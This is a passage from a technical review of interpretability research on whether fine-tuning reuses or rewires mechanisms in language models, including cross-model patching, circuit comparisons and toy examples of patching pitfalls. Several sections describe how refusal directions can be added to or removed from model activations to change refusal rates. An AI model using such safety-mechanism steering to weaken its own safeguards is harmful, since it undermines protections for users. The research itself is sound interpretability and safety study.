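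Released models have usually had much heavier training than (IA)³. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with released versions that had been through SFT alone or a full course of fine-tuning. They tested whether facts, a sense of what is true, and refusal carry over from one version to the other, with different results for each.

To study facts, Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model whether each was true. They began with ordinary activation patching within one model, copying the residual stream from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one. The layers and tokens that mattered were almost the same in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version. The correlations between the two models' maps of patching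 effects were between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven datasets. But they set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing, so the correlations are little help in judging whether the weaker effects differ.

Du and colleagues then made the same replacement across models. Both the statement and the weights changed, so this was not strict cross-model patching. Activations from the pretrained model almost always worked in the fine-tuned model, but those from the fine-tuned model often failed in the pretrained one. They conclude that fine-tuned models can still use the old representations of facts and have also developed new ones. The successful transfers are good evidence that the old representations still work, but the failures are weaker evidence for new ones because a patch can fail for other reasons.

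The experiments on truthfulness and refusal moved a direction between models instead of copying activations. The truthfulness direction is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. Adding it to the residual stream pushes a model towards answering "TRUE", and subtracting it pushes towards "FALSE". In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, the pretrained model's direction worked about as well as the Instruct model's own. On a scale where 1 is a complete change of answer, their effects differed by at most 0.04 on six datasets. The pretrained direction was also nearly as good at separating true statements from false ones, and on some datasets slightly better.

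Refusal transferred much less well. Du and colleagues computed the refusal direction as the average activation on 128 harmful requests minus the average on 128 harmless ones. They added it to each fine-tuned model's activations while the model read 100 harmless requests, and counted the answers that began with a phrase such as "I can't". If the pretrained and fine-tuned models represent refusal in the same way, the pretrained model's direction should also cause refusals.

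| Fine-tuned model | Refusals with no direction added | With its own direction | With the pretrained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The SFT model is the exception, because the pretrained direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the pretrained model. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT left this model especially prone to refusing, and that DPO may have reduced the tendency in the Instruct model. But the SFT model comes from a separate project, Tulu 3, and Meta's Instruct model was not built from it, so the difference could be due to the training data or to many other choices.

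The SFT model's direction also made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests. Two separate fine-tuning processes therefore produced compatible representations of refusal. This would be unlikely if each had built refusal from scratch, so something in the pretrained model or in typical training data probably shaped both.

Another measurement suggests that the pretrained direction works better in Qwen than the table indicates. Du and colleagues tested how far each fine-tuned model's refusals of harmful requests depend on that direction. Its effect was about 89% as large as that of the model's own direction in Qwen, 11% in Gemma and 3% in Llama Instruct. This measurement ignores the length of the vector, but adding a vector has less effect if the vector is short. Qwen's pretrained direction may therefore point the right way but be too short to cause many refusals. This wouldn't explain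 the results for Gemma or Llama, which were poor in both tests.

In Llama, the prompts for the pretrained and Instruct models are also formatted differently, and one model's direction comes from the fourth-to-last token while the other's comes from the last. These differences could explain some of the difference between the directions. In Gemma, both directions come from the last token, but the transfer still mostly failed.

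### Refusal in pretrained models

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran the transfer in the opposite direction, from the chat model to the pretrained one. They first gave 100 harmful requests to pretrained versions of Qwen-1.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-1-7B, which refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the pretrained models were already distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

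When Kissane and colleagues added the chat model's refusal direction to pretrained Qwen or Gemma, the model refused more than 88% of harmful requests. This shows that the later layers of a pretrained model can turn the chat model's direction into a refusal. This alone is modest evidence of a shared mechanism, since a vector that merely promoted the words "I'm sorry" might do the same. They also found that the pretrained models' own refusals depend on the chat model's direction. They conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

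Their result for Gemma seems to conflict with the 9% in the table, but one experiment moved a direction from the chat model to the pretrained model and the other did the reverse. Both results could hold if the chat model's direction contains what the pretrained model uses for refusal, while the pretrained model's direction lacks something that refusal in the chat model now depends on. Fine-tuning would then have extended the existing mechanism. In Qwen, where both studies found signs of a shared direction, fine-tuning may have done little more than strengthen that mechanism.

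The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear. The chat model's direction caused refusals in the pretrained model, but the pretrained model's own refusals did not seem to depend on a single direction. They were also short and blunt, while the chat model's refusals included long moral explanations. Adding the pretrained model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model responds that it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out.

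LLaMA 1's training data predates the release of ChatGPT. Qwen and Gemma came later, and their pretraining text may include refusals that ChatGPT wrote. A commenter on the post also points out that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Qwen2's developers included instruction data and text written by Qwen 1.5 models. If Qwen 1.5 had similar training, it is a "base model" only in a loose sense.

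These data can't explain every refusal, since LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests. In a test reported in the discussion, Pythia-12B, which was trained on a public collection of text from before ChatGPT, refused 13%. The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt began by describing a helpful assistant, Pythia refused all the harmful requests, though many of the refusals were incompetent. Pretrained models may have learned from ordinary text that an assistant refuses some requests, without learning the particular way chat models refuse.

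### Reuse or addition

More recent work supports the view that a mechanism for refusal exists before safety training. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that pretrained models refuse between 15% and 48% of harmful requests, and traces these refusals to circuits with less than 1% of a model's parameters. Each circuit, running alone, refused every harmful request in the test. A circuit that refused all requests, harmful or not, would get the same score, so the result is stronger evidence that these circuits can produce refusals than that they can recognise harm.

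Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse by reusing components that were not previously a safety mechanism. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) studied models that learned copying tasks in pretraining and then learned to refuse one of them. Patching within the fine-tuned models showed that refusal ran through the components that had mattered most for copying. Where pretraining had balanced the tasks, this sharing seemed to make the models refuse tasks they should have done. The 20,000 neurons in Llama 2 could also have had a different purpose before fine-tuning, because Chen and colleagues found them by how much they changed, not by what they did before.

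Safety training most clearly reuses a pretrained model's ability to refuse. Pretrained models refuse some requests without any safety training, and they refuse more when given a chat model's refusal direction. In related work on instruction-tuned models, Loos and Eberle found that a trained habit of refusing harmless requests transferred to the base model with the KV cache.

Safety training seems to add more to the signal that triggers a refusal. The pretrained direction has little effect in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct or Gemma, and in the artificial language that Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied, the new weights acted mainly on unsafe requests. Qwen provides the best evidence that the signal is reused too, but its pretraining text may already contain refusals from chat models, in which case its "existing" mechanism could be partly a copy of another model's safety training.

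## The case that fine-tuning builds or rewires computation

Studies of object tracking and refusal were likely to find that fine-tuning reuses old mechanisms, because the base models could already do both to some extent. Improving a working mechanism is probably the easiest way for training to reduce the loss. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to earlier work in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, and add that some of that work used models fine-tuned on general data rather than on the task itself.

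Researchers have a practical reason to choose tasks that the base model already does well, since they can't trace a circuit in it unless the circuit produces some behaviour. But results from these tasks are weak evidence about what fine-tuning does when the base model starts out doing badly.

### Arithmetic that the base model mostly got wrong

Wang and colleagues therefore chose mathematical tasks with a lot of room for improvement. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, before and after fine-tuning all its weights.

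| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9% | 63.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 100.0% |

They traced a circuit in the base model and at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning, mostly with LoRA. They treated the model as a graph, in which the nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and the edges are the connections between them. To score an edge $e$, they compared a normal prompt with a corrupted one, such as the same sum with the plus sign changed to a minus:

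$$\text{score}(e) \approx \left|\,(e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \nabla_{e_k} L\,\right|$$

The first factor is the change in the activation passed along the edge. The second is the sensitivity of the loss $L$ to that activation, averaged over five points between the two prompts. The score estimates the effect of patching the edge without patching it. Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges, and the resulting circuits reproduced more than 70% of each model's performance, and usually more than 80%. They compared circuits traced separately in each version of the model and did not copy activations between versions.

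From one checkpoint to the next, the share of edges that changed was two to three times the share of nodes that did. Both changes slowed as accuracy rose. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and most edge changes were in the middle layers. In two larger models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion weights, edges also changed more than nodes. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises connections into a new circuit, whereas Prakash and colleagues had concluded that Goat-7B tracks objects with an improved version of Llama's circuit, plus some additional components.

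The difference between edges and nodes comes partly from how changes are counted. A head stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges is in the top 5%. If a head has ten such edges and training replaces nine of them, that counts as eighteen edge changes (nine removed and nine added) but no node changes. An edge near the cut-off can also drop out at one checkpoint and return at the next, which counts as two changes.

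The edge count also can't distinguish a new connection from an old one that has become stronger. Wang and colleagues repeated some of the training with (IA)³, which only rescales activations that the model already computes. They still report new circuits, with fewer changes overall but more changes in edges than in nodes. If rescaling alone can produce a "new" circuit by this measure, the measure is weak evidence that fine-tuning builds new computation.

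In a further experiment, the researchers trained again with a larger LoRA rank in the five layers where the edges had changed most. Accuracy on sums up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers had the larger rank. The layers with the most edge changes therefore seem to be good places to train, but the experiment doesn't test whether the new edges produce the right answers.

The original objection still partly applies to these tasks, because Pythia got nearly half of the easiest sums right before fine-tuning and so had some ability to build on. Sums up to 500 are a better test. On those, the base model's circuit mostly reproduces wrong answers, so a circuit that produces right answers would have to differ from it somewhere.

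### When two circuits count as the same

The same components can compute different things. Suppose a model takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and has four components. Head A passes on $a$, head B passes on $b$, MLP C doubles its input, and MLP D adds its inputs and writes the answer.

- **Before fine-tuning:** A feeds C, and C and B feed D. The model computes $2a + b$.
- **After fine-tuning:** B feeds C, and C and A feed D. The model computes $a + 2b$.

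For inputs 3 and 5, the answer changes from 11 to 13, though every component still does the same job. Researchers often measure the similarity of two circuits with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items in both circuits divided by the number in either. The node overlap here is 4/4, or 1. The edge overlap is 1/5, or 0.2, because the circuits share only the connection from C to D.

We could reasonably call these the same mechanism if we want to know which parts of the model matter, but not if we want to know what the model computes. If we copy C's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model, D receives 10 from C and 5 from B, and answers 15. Neither model gives this answer on its own, because C carries a different quantity after fine-tuning. By contrast, when Prakash and colleagues copied Goat's position signal into Llama, Llama found the right object more often. Patching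 is a stricter test of sameness than comparing lists of heads, because its result depends on what the heads pass on.

A model can also keep the same behaviour while using different heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the heads that carry grammatical number during pretraining. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all of this information at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. No model in the study had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000, and the leading heads often changed after the behaviour had stabilised. A change of heads after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned a new method.

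Edges are also less definite in a transformer than in a circuit diagram, because every head can read everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. An edge is strong if the later head's weights pick up the direction in which the earlier component writes, and weak if they mostly don't. The difference between "rewiring" and "strengthening" is therefore partly one of degree.

### A circuit trained to give the wrong name

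Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, give a real example of familiar heads producing the opposite answer. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, where the right answer is "Mary" and the repeated name is "John", and used the known circuit to track changes in each group of heads.

They first trained on 6,360 correct sentences. The logit difference between the right and wrong names rose from 3.55 to 11.56 after three passes through the data, and to 26.83 after 100. Components outside the original circuit contributed 2.2 of this difference after three passes and only 0.41 after 100. The original heads performed the same functions more strongly, and one backup head began to work as a regular one. Cross-model patching supported this, since copying attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original improved the original's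 performance. This is clear evidence of strengthening, but GPT-2 small already chose the right name almost every time before fine-tuning, so the task is the kind that Wang and colleagues object to.

The researchers then trained the original model on corrupted sentences that ended with the repeated name, as in "John gave a drink to John". After five passes, the logit difference fell to −11.06. The heads that had copied "Mary" now promoted "John", and those that had suppressed "Mary" now suppressed "John". The heads that had steered attention away from the repeated name now had almost no influence. When the researchers patched attention patterns from the corrupted model into the original, the largest effects were in the heads of the original circuit and a few others.

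Chhabra and colleagues conclude that corrupted training alters existing mechanisms and doesn't introduce new ones. This is mostly true of which heads are involved, but the model now follows the opposite rule and no longer relies on one of the original steps, so it is hard to call this the same mechanism. As in the example with four components, the old parts now compute something different.

Retraining the corrupted models on correct sentences restored their performance and returned the heads to their original roles. The circuits found after this retraining reproduced 95% and 96% of the retrained models' performance, but these figures don't measure how closely the circuits resemble the original one. The evidence that the old mechanism returned comes from individual heads, such as one in layer 9 that went back to copying the right name. The corrupted models may have kept traces of the old circuit,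 or the same data might have led GPT-2 to these heads anyway. A comparison with a model learning the task for the first time, like the one Jain and colleagues used for counting, would help to separate these explanations.

### Facts that the base model never had

The reuse view explains improved skills more easily than new knowledge. A model can improve a skill by adjusting components that already perform it, but a base model can't contain a fact that somebody invented after its training. If each new fact picks one name out of 1,000, fine-tuning has to store about 10 bits per fact ($\log_2 1000 \approx 10$). Whether the model needs new computation to retrieve that information is an open question.

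In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues invented 1,000 films, each with two real actors, and fine-tuned four models of between 1 and 3 billion weights on short texts about them. One of the four, Gemma, was already instruction-tuned. They then asked each model to complete sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the five most likely next tokens.

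The researchers ran each prompt through the model one token at a time, choosing either the base model's weights or the fine-tuned weights for each token. The KV cache stored the results, so the computation at later tokens could use results from earlier tokens even when the weights differed. Unlike an activation patch, this method does not overwrite the information that reaches a component, which makes it easier to tell whether the component retrieves the fact or just passes it on.

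Using the fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except at these positions left accuracy close to zero. Nief and colleagues identify two routes to the answer:

- **Enrichment:** while the model reads "Brad Pitt", the fine-tuned weights add information about his co-star to the residual stream at that position. The base model's weights can then retrieve it at the last token.
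- **Recall:** the base model's weights process the name, and the fine-tuned weights retrieve the co-star at the last token.

Some models needed both routes, while others did well on some sentences with only one. Recall was stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the two older models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films. The same two positions mattered, though each route alone was weaker.

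Cases where enrichment alone is enough fit the reuse view quite well. The base model's weights retrieve a fact that was not in their training data, so fine-tuning must have stored it in a form that the existing retrieval mechanism could use. At least the last step of the computation therefore predates fine-tuning.

Recall seems to require more from fine-tuning. A model trained on "A starred with B" usually fails to learn "B starred with A", and the researchers used this to find out what more is needed. They trained a "task model" on each pair of actors in one order and a "relation model" on both orders, then tested both models on the order that the task model had not seen. Both had been trained on sentences of this form, but only the relation model had learned the answers.

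In Gemma and Llama, the task model needed only the relation model's attention output matrices and feed-forward layers at the last token to do nearly as well as it did with all of the relation model's weights there. The output matrices determine what the attention heads write, while the weights that determine where the heads attend could stay the same. But when the researchers started from the base model, recall also needed attention weights from the task model. Fine-tuning had therefore taught the models both the facts and how to look up facts of this kind. Loos and Eberle found that capabilities such as JSON extraction mostly don't transfer through the KV cache, which also suggests that some skills need the new weights while the model generates text.

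### Training for a different objective

Stronger evidence of rewiring comes from training that changes the model's basic task. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two ordinary 7B language models with versions that other researchers had retrained as masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides. Kong and colleagues scored edges in each model separately with Wang and colleagues' method and kept the top 1,000.

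| Task | Model pair | Edges in common, out of 1,000 | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | Qwen2.5 and Dream | about 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Name completion | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | about 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 and Dream | about 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | about 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

Countdown asks the model to combine several numbers into an expression that equals a target. The important computation, located by averaging the layers weighted by the importance of their components, moved from the middle of the network to its early layers. Almost none of the top edges stayed the same. The researchers analysed only problems that both models in a pair had solved, so failures by one model can't explain the difference.

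Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining largely preserves old pathways when the earlier text determines the answer, and reorganises them when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The evidence for reorganisation is stronger than the evidence for preservation. Even on name completion, the paired models shared at most a third of their top edges. In the Qwen pair, the 100 most important components overlapped about as little for name completion as for Countdown. The move to earlier layers is the clearest difference between the tasks. This retraining is a bigger change than ordinary fine-tuning, because it gives the model a new objective and lets tokens attend to later ones.

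### The reply from the reuse view

Ordinary instruction tuning seems to preserve much more. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three pretrained models with their instruct versions on prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The instruct models went along with the false claim much less often. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the rate fell from 87% to 37%.

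Pandere and colleagues decided in advance how to interpret the results. If behaviour changes and the overlap between the most important heads is above 0.6, they call the model "gated", meaning that the same heads have more or less influence. If the overlap is below 0.3, they call it "rewired". The head overlaps were 0.74 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.82 in Gemma. Of the 50 strongest edges, the two versions shared 38 in Llama, 28 in Qwen and 35 in Gemma. Switching off the heads that favour the prompt also made both versions less likely to accept the false claim. They conclude that instruction tuning gated all three models.

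This is good evidence that the same heads still matter, but the rule favours that conclusion. It uses edge overlap only to divide gating into subtypes, so the example with four components would count as gating even though the model computes something else. The task is another that suits the reuse view, because the base models could already use either the prompt or their stored knowledge, and the instruct models differed mainly in how often they used each.

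Researchers need to know what the base model can already compute to tell whether fine-tuning strengthens a mechanism or builds one. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to add 47 and 38, which involves carrying a 1. If it only strengthens a mechanism, the base model should already represent the carried 1, perhaps weakly, even when it gets such sums wrong. Scaling the base model's existing components and connections up or down should then produce most of the improvement. If fine-tuning builds something, the new skill should depend on a step or connection that has no useful effect in the base model. No rescaling of the base model's components and connections should make up for the missing part, and removing that part from the fine-tuned model should remove the improvement.

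A successful patch from the fine-tuned model wouldn't settle whether fine-tuning built new computation. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), copying attention patterns from a later pretraining checkpoint into an earlier one gave the earlier model a capability it had not yet learned. The earlier model could use these patterns but did not yet produce them. The rescaling test avoids this problem because it gives the base model nothing that the fine-tuned model computed. Its result would still need checking on new problems, since fitting enough adjustable scales could teach the base model part of the task.

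## What a successful or failed patch proves

A patching score measures how far a swap moves the output. Any claim about what fine-tuning did to the network is an inference from that score, and several natural inferences are wrong. Toy models with two or three steps help us check these inferences, because we decide exactly what fine-tuning changed.

### Success does not locate the change

Suppose the base model computes $a = x$ and then outputs $b = 2a$. Fine-tuning changes the first step to $a = 3x$ and leaves the second step unchanged. For $x = 1$, the base model outputs 2 and the fine-tuned model outputs 6. The table shows what happens if the base model receives one piece of the fine-tuned model.

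| Piece from the fine-tuned model | Output | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation $a$ | 6 | 1 |
| Activation $b$ | 6 | 1 |
| Weight in the first step | 6 | 1 |
| Weight in the second step | 2 | 0 |

Copying $b$ from the donor closes the whole gap even though fine-tuning did not change the second step, because the donor computed $b$ from its own $a$. Only the weight swaps show which step fine-tuning changed.

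Sun and colleagues developed weight patching to make this distinction in real models. They compared Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights to their instruct versions on six kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters or using no commas. For each kind, they found a direction for following the instruction by averaging the difference between the instruct model's activations with and without it. They then gave the base model the instruct weights of one head or neuron at a time and measured how much of the gap along this direction each swap closed. For comparison, they copied activations instead, using the same prompts and score.

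On the capital-letters task in the 3B model, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight swaps mostly identified neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but giving the base model the instruct weights for those heads restored little of it. The early neurons had larger effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons contain much of the change, the middle heads collect and pass on its results, and later neurons turn them into text.

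They also traced each of the 20 top heads back to the 200 neurons that supported it most. On average, weight patching had already picked out about 35% of these neurons. This is far more than expected by chance in a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but some agreement was likely because the tracing and the quick method for ranking neurons both multiply weight changes by gradients.

The comparison also favours neurons over heads. For a head, Sun and colleagues swapped only the query and output matrices, because several heads share keys and values in the newer Llama models. An activation patch copies the head's whole output, including any effect of changed keys and values. Sun and colleagues also tested putting the top 5% of components from each ranking into the base model, and those from the weight ranking restored more of its performance. But this test also swaps weights, so it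 favours components chosen by a weight swap.

Swapping every neuron one by one took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for the 13B model, while the gradient approximation took less than half a minute for either. The approximate list of the top 1,000 neurons contained 80% of the exact list from swapping in the 3B model, but only 49% in the 13B model.

A weight swap can also miss a change that matters. Suppose fine-tuning also changes the toy model's second step, so that $b = 3a$ whenever $a$ is above 2. Swapping only the second step into the base model has no effect, because $a$ is still 1 there. Swapping only the first step gives 6, and swapping both gives 9, the fine-tuned model's output. A late component can therefore score zero because its new weights still receive the base model's inputs. This makes early components look more important, which may explain part of the pattern that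 Sun and colleagues found.

### Failure does not show that a mechanism is new

Now suppose the model passes a number from one step to the next as a vector with two entries. The base model writes $h = (x, 0)$, and the next step reads the first entry by taking the dot product with $(1, 0)$. Fine-tuning rotates both vectors by 90 degrees, so the model writes $(0, x)$ and reads with $(0, 1)$. Its output is still $x$, but copying the fine-tuned vector into the base model gives

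$$(1, 0) \cdot (0, x) = 0$$

The mechanism is the same in every respect except the direction it uses, and the patch still destroys the output. The recovery score isn't defined here, because the two models give the same answer. If fine-tuning also makes the vector three times as long, the outputs for $x = 1$ are 1 and 3, and the patched output is still 0. The score is then

$$\frac{0 - 1}{3 - 1} = -0.5$$

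Fine-tuning has only strengthened an old mechanism and rotated it, but the patch has a negative score.

A smaller rotation does less harm, because rotating by an angle $\theta$ preserves a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the signal. This is 71% at 45 degrees and 99% at 8 degrees. Lee and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.99 between weights before and after DPO, which correspond to rotations of at most about 8 degrees, although activations can change by more.

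Fine-tuning is unlikely to rotate the whole residual stream, because every component that reads it would have to rotate too. A rotation is easier inside an attention head, where the output matrix can reverse a rotation made by the value matrix and leave the head's output unchanged. Patching the values between the models would then fail, but patching the head's output would work. When a patch fails, trying it at a nearby point is therefore a quick check. Researchers can also fit a map between the two models' activations on some prompts and test it on others, but a flexible map might perform part of the computation itself.

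*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares how two released versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct represent the carried 1 in addition. The base model is the checkpoint after SFT, so it is already instruction-tuned. The final version had further training with DPO and with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

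For example, 23 + 54 and 28 + 59 both end in 7, but only the second carries a 1 into the tens column. If activations copied from the second problem into the first contain the carry, they should change the first answer from 77 to 87. Dalton took activations from just before the model computed the relevant column and tested all four combinations of the two checkpoints, with either one supplying the activations and either one supplying the later layers. If training had changed how the model represents a carry, each checkpoint's later layers should respond best to its own activations.

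Copying between checkpoints might disturb the later layers whatever the carry is. Dalton therefore used a same-input control, which copies activations from the same problem across the checkpoints, and subtracted its effect:

$$\text{carry effect} = m(\text{opposite carry}) - m(\text{same problem})$$

Here $m$ is the log probability of the digit that the opposite carry predicts, minus the log probability of the original digit. The baseline is copying activations from the same problem, which is the experiment in ordinary cross-model patching. The table shows the carry effects at layer 27.

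| Source of the activations | Later layers from SFT checkpoint | Later layers from final model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Final model | 0.21 | 0.27 |

An effect of 0.29 multiplies the odds of the new digit over the old one by about 1.3. The effects of the two single-checkpoint combinations add up to 0.56 and those of the two mixed ones to 0.59, so the later layers showed no larger effect when combined with their own checkpoint. Dalton reports a difference of −0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.084 to 0.030.

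This is weak evidence that the representation stayed the same. It comes from only 15 pairs of problems, and Dalton calls it exploratory because the main test had already failed. On 64 purpose-built pairs, the patch's average effect was slightly below zero, even within one checkpoint, and the patch never produced the complete answer that the swapped carry predicted. A patch that barely transfers the carry can't show much about whether two checkpoints represent it differently.

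The failed patch does not show that the carry was missing either. A linear classifier could read the incoming carry from the activations at the end of the prompt with average accuracy of 71% in the SFT checkpoint and 74% in the final model, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton also tried pushing activations along the classifier's direction and swapping a learned subspace of about 2,100 dimensions. The subspace swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases in the SFT checkpoint and 12.5% in the final model. The model may spread the carry over many tokens and layers, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places.

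Swapping the written reasoning showed a clearer difference. On 100 problems, the SFT checkpoint answered 89% correctly after reading its own reasoning and 96% after reading the final model's. The final model answered 91% correctly after reading the SFT checkpoint's reasoning and 95% after reading its own. Accuracy therefore depended mostly on the reasoning text rather than on which model read it. But the two checkpoints had scored 99% and 98% with no reasoning, so the experiment mainly shows that the final model's reasoning led to fewer mistakes than the SFT checkpoint's.

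### Effects that don't add up

Suppose fine-tuning raises the outputs of two components, A and B, from 0 to 1. The table gives recovery scores for patching one component at a time, in both directions, under three rules for combining the outputs.

| Model's output | New A or new B into the base model | Old A or old B into the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| $A + B$ | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| $A \times B$ | 0 each | 1 each |
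| The larger of $A$ and $B$ | 1 each | 0 each |

A single score measures a component's share of the effect only in the first row. In the other two rows, where the components are jointly necessary or back each other up, patching one component at a time misses both in one direction. Patching both together gives a score of 1 in every case.

Effects like the one in the second row occur in real models. Sun and colleagues found that disabling a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda suggest that patching neighbouring layers together can have a larger effect than the separate patches combined because the layers may do a calculation that none of them can do alone, or because the joint patch may stop unpatched layers in between from adding the wrong information. They recommend patching single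 layers first, and several together only when the individual effects are small.

Components that work against the behaviour can also make an incomplete patch look complete. Suppose fine-tuning adds 1 unit through each of three helpful heads and removes 1 unit through a harmful one, for a net gap of 2. Patching two of the helpful heads then gives a perfect score, even though it misses half the heads that changed. Yang and colleagues found a lot of this cancellation in DPO, and Heimersheim and Nanda call the problem unsolved. A partial remedy is to measure the KL divergence between the patched model's full next-word distribution and the donor's. This penalises any departure from the donor, but it also counts differences unrelated to the behaviour under study.

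### Late patches transfer everything

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and promotes "Prize". If the prompt contains random words instead, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring only the head's output or only the vector for "Peace" does not. If the prompt is "Nobel Peace", corrupting any of these parts breaks the completion.

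To restore the behaviour, a patch needs to cover only a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points that all the relevant information passes through. The residual stream after the last layer is always such a cross-section, so copying all of it at the final token makes the recipient produce the donor's next word, provided both models convert the stream into words in the same way. This would work even if the two models solved the problem by unrelated methods.

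Patching one layer after another is more informative, because the score should rise around the layers where the difference appears. The size of the rise is still hard to interpret. Suppose fine-tuning changes both steps of the first toy model, from $a = x$ and $b = 2a$ to $a = 3x$ and $b = 4a$. For $x = 1$, the outputs are 2 and 12. Copying the new $a$ into the base model gives 6, and copying the old $a$ into the fine-tuned model gives 4, so the scores are

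$$\frac{6 - 2}{12 - 2} = 0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4 - 12}{2 - 12} = 0.8$$

The first step accounts for 40% of the change by the first calculation and 80% by the second. Both figures are correct, because the two changes multiply each other and so the first step has no single share on this scale. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied effects add up, both calculations give 61%. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference partly for a similar reason, since components add their outputs to the residual stream and their direct effects on the logits also roughly add up.

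### Behaviour that neither model has

A patched model is a network that nobody trained, so it can produce outputs that neither original model would. Suppose a base model repeats distances in miles, with one component passing on the number and another writing the unit. After fine-tuning, the first component converts the number to kilometres and the second writes "kilometres". For a distance of 5 miles, the base model writes "5 miles" and the fine-tuned model writes "8 kilometres". Copying only the first component's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model gives "8 miles", which is wrong. If the score depends only on the number, this patch still has full recovery.

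Many components in real models depend on each other in this way, and fine-tuning can change them together. The later layers of a hybrid may then receive combinations of activations that neither original model normally produces. Scores outside the range of the two original models, which Laubrock warns about, are one possible sign of this.

Zhang and Nanda found related evidence within a single model, GPT-2 small. In the name-completion task, the heads that copy the right name normally give it 58% of their attention. When the researchers added noise to the repeated name, these heads gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Restoring the heads that steer them then recovered only 0.49 of the normal preference for the right name. When the researchers instead corrupted the prompt by swapping one name for another, restoring the same heads recovered 1.04. The restored activations were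 correct in both cases, but the noise had stopped the rest of the network from working normally. It is much less clear whether hybrids of a base and a fine-tuned model often have this problem, since fine-tuning usually changes activations less than noise does.

### Controls

A common control is to patch random components, but these should be components that fine-tuning changed about as much as the chosen ones. The random neurons that Chen and colleagues patched did not meet this condition. Dalton used a stricter control, comparing the effect of pushing activations along the carry direction with that of equally large pushes in three random directions at right angles to it. Pushing along the carry direction raised the log odds of the predicted answer by 0.004 more than the random pushes did in the SFT checkpoint, and by 0.002 less in the final model. Neither difference was distinguishable from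 zero.

A second control is to check that the output still makes sense and that the patch changed only what it should. Dalton chose problems in which reversing a carry should change exactly one digit, so any other change would be a sign of damage. The learned subspace swap left all the other digits intact in 90% of cases in the final model but only 63% in the SFT checkpoint. For ordinary text, perplexity and performance on unrelated tasks can be used as similar checks.

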